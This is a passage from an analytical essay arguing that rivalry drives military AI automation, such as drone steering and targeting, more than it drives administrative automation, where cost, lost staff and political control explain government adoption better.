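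Timing is more useful as evidence of why governments automate administration. Britain tried Copilot after an American company began to sell it, and Bessent turned to AI after the tax agency had lost staff. Neither step followed a foreign government's success in running its tax or benefit offices with AI. Rivalry could still encourage automation indirectly if leaders believe that a cheaper state leaves more money for defence, but none of these three governments made that its main argument.

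Rivalry is one cause of automation in military command. Its effect is strongest in Ukraine, where a better drone can decide a fight the same day. It is weaker in the United States and China, where commercial opportunity and domestic politics matter as well as fear of falling behind. Rivalry has pushed armies to automate steering, the search for targets and parts of planning much more than the decision to attack. The V2U drone may be an exception, and the new American doctrine could make it easier to automate that decision in other systems.

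Cost, lost staff and political control explain these cases of automation in administration better than rivalry does. Three governments are a small sample, and China's civil administration might differ. But failures and reversals in civil offices have so far led to complaints, bad publicity and abandoned projects, and no foreign power has gained territory from them. A government dissatisfied with AI in its benefits office can still stop using it.
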